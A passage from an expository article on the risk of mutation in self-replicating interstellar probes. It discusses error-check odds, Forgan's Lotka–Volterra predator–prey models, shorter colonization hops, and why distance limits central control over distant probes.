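A mutation would have to get past the probe's error checks, leave it able to function, be copied into its descendants and help them multiply. Becoming a predator probably takes several changes, such as recognising other probes, catching them and using their parts. Suppose each change gets past the checks once in a billion copies. If a predator needs five changes at once, the chance is one in $10^{45}$ per copy, so it would almost certainly never happen among 100 billion probes. If a probe needs only one change to lose a limit on how many copies it makes, about 100 of the 100 billion would lose it. Designers could add several independent limits, but each probe would have to check that all of them still worked, or the failures could accumulate over generations.

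*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* treats the ability to evolve as an undesirable trait in a manufacturing system. It notes that a machine able to replicate from a wide range of materials may be better at surviving in different environments, which may also make it more evolvable. Designers can restrict a factory on Earth to a few special inputs, but they can't do this for a probe that has to use whatever it finds around another star.

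Forgan tested the predator explanation in *Predator-prey behaviour in self-replicating interstellar probes* (2019) with Lotka–Volterra models, which ecologists use for predators and prey. In the simplest version, $N$ prey multiply at the rate $r$, and $P$ predators die at the rate $m$ unless they catch prey:

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=rN-aNP,\qquad \frac{dP}{dt}=baNP-mP.$$

Here $a$ measures how easily predators catch prey, and $b$ is the number of new predators that each catch supports. Predators decline whenever there are fewer than $m/(ab)$ prey, which gives the prey a chance to recover. For example, if a tenth of the predators die every thousand years, each predator catches a billionth of the prey in that time, and ten catches support one new predator, the prey population averages a billion. Forgan found that large numbers of prey probes could persist throughout the galaxy, so predators do not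 explain why we see no probes.

In a later Lotka–Volterra model, presented as more realistic, the mutants instead drove the original probes to extinction and then spread through the galaxy. This makes predators an even worse explanation for the empty sky, because there would still be plenty of probes. The original designers would lose control of the whole population. Both models assume that the mutants have already appeared, so neither can be used to estimate how likely they are to appear.

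Using fewer generations of probes would reduce the danger. If probes cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in hops of ten light years, the crossing takes about 10,000 generations. A mutant with a 1% advantage needs only about 1,400 of those to grow from one in a million to half of the population. With hops of 1,000 light years, there are only 100 generations, and the mutant's share grows to less than three in a million. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg went further and argued that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. According to *Relativistic Colonization*, each probe would then copy itself and send the copies to every star in its galaxy. Selection would have very little time to act before every star was occupied, though it could resume afterwards among neighbouring systems.

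Distance also prevents a central authority from responding quickly. Suppose a mutant appears 10,000 light years from the centre and its descendants double every thousand years. The news takes 10,000 years to reach the centre, and a reply takes at least another 10,000. By then there could be about a million mutants. A singleton that covered a galaxy would therefore have to rely on local probes that shared its goals and could act without orders. Its control would depend on how accurately the probes had copied those goals.

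Local enforcement creates its own risk, because a probe that polices other probes must be able to find, identify and destroy them, and these are most of the abilities a predator needs. A single fault in how it decides which other probes are mutants might then turn it into a predator, whereas the earlier example required five changes.
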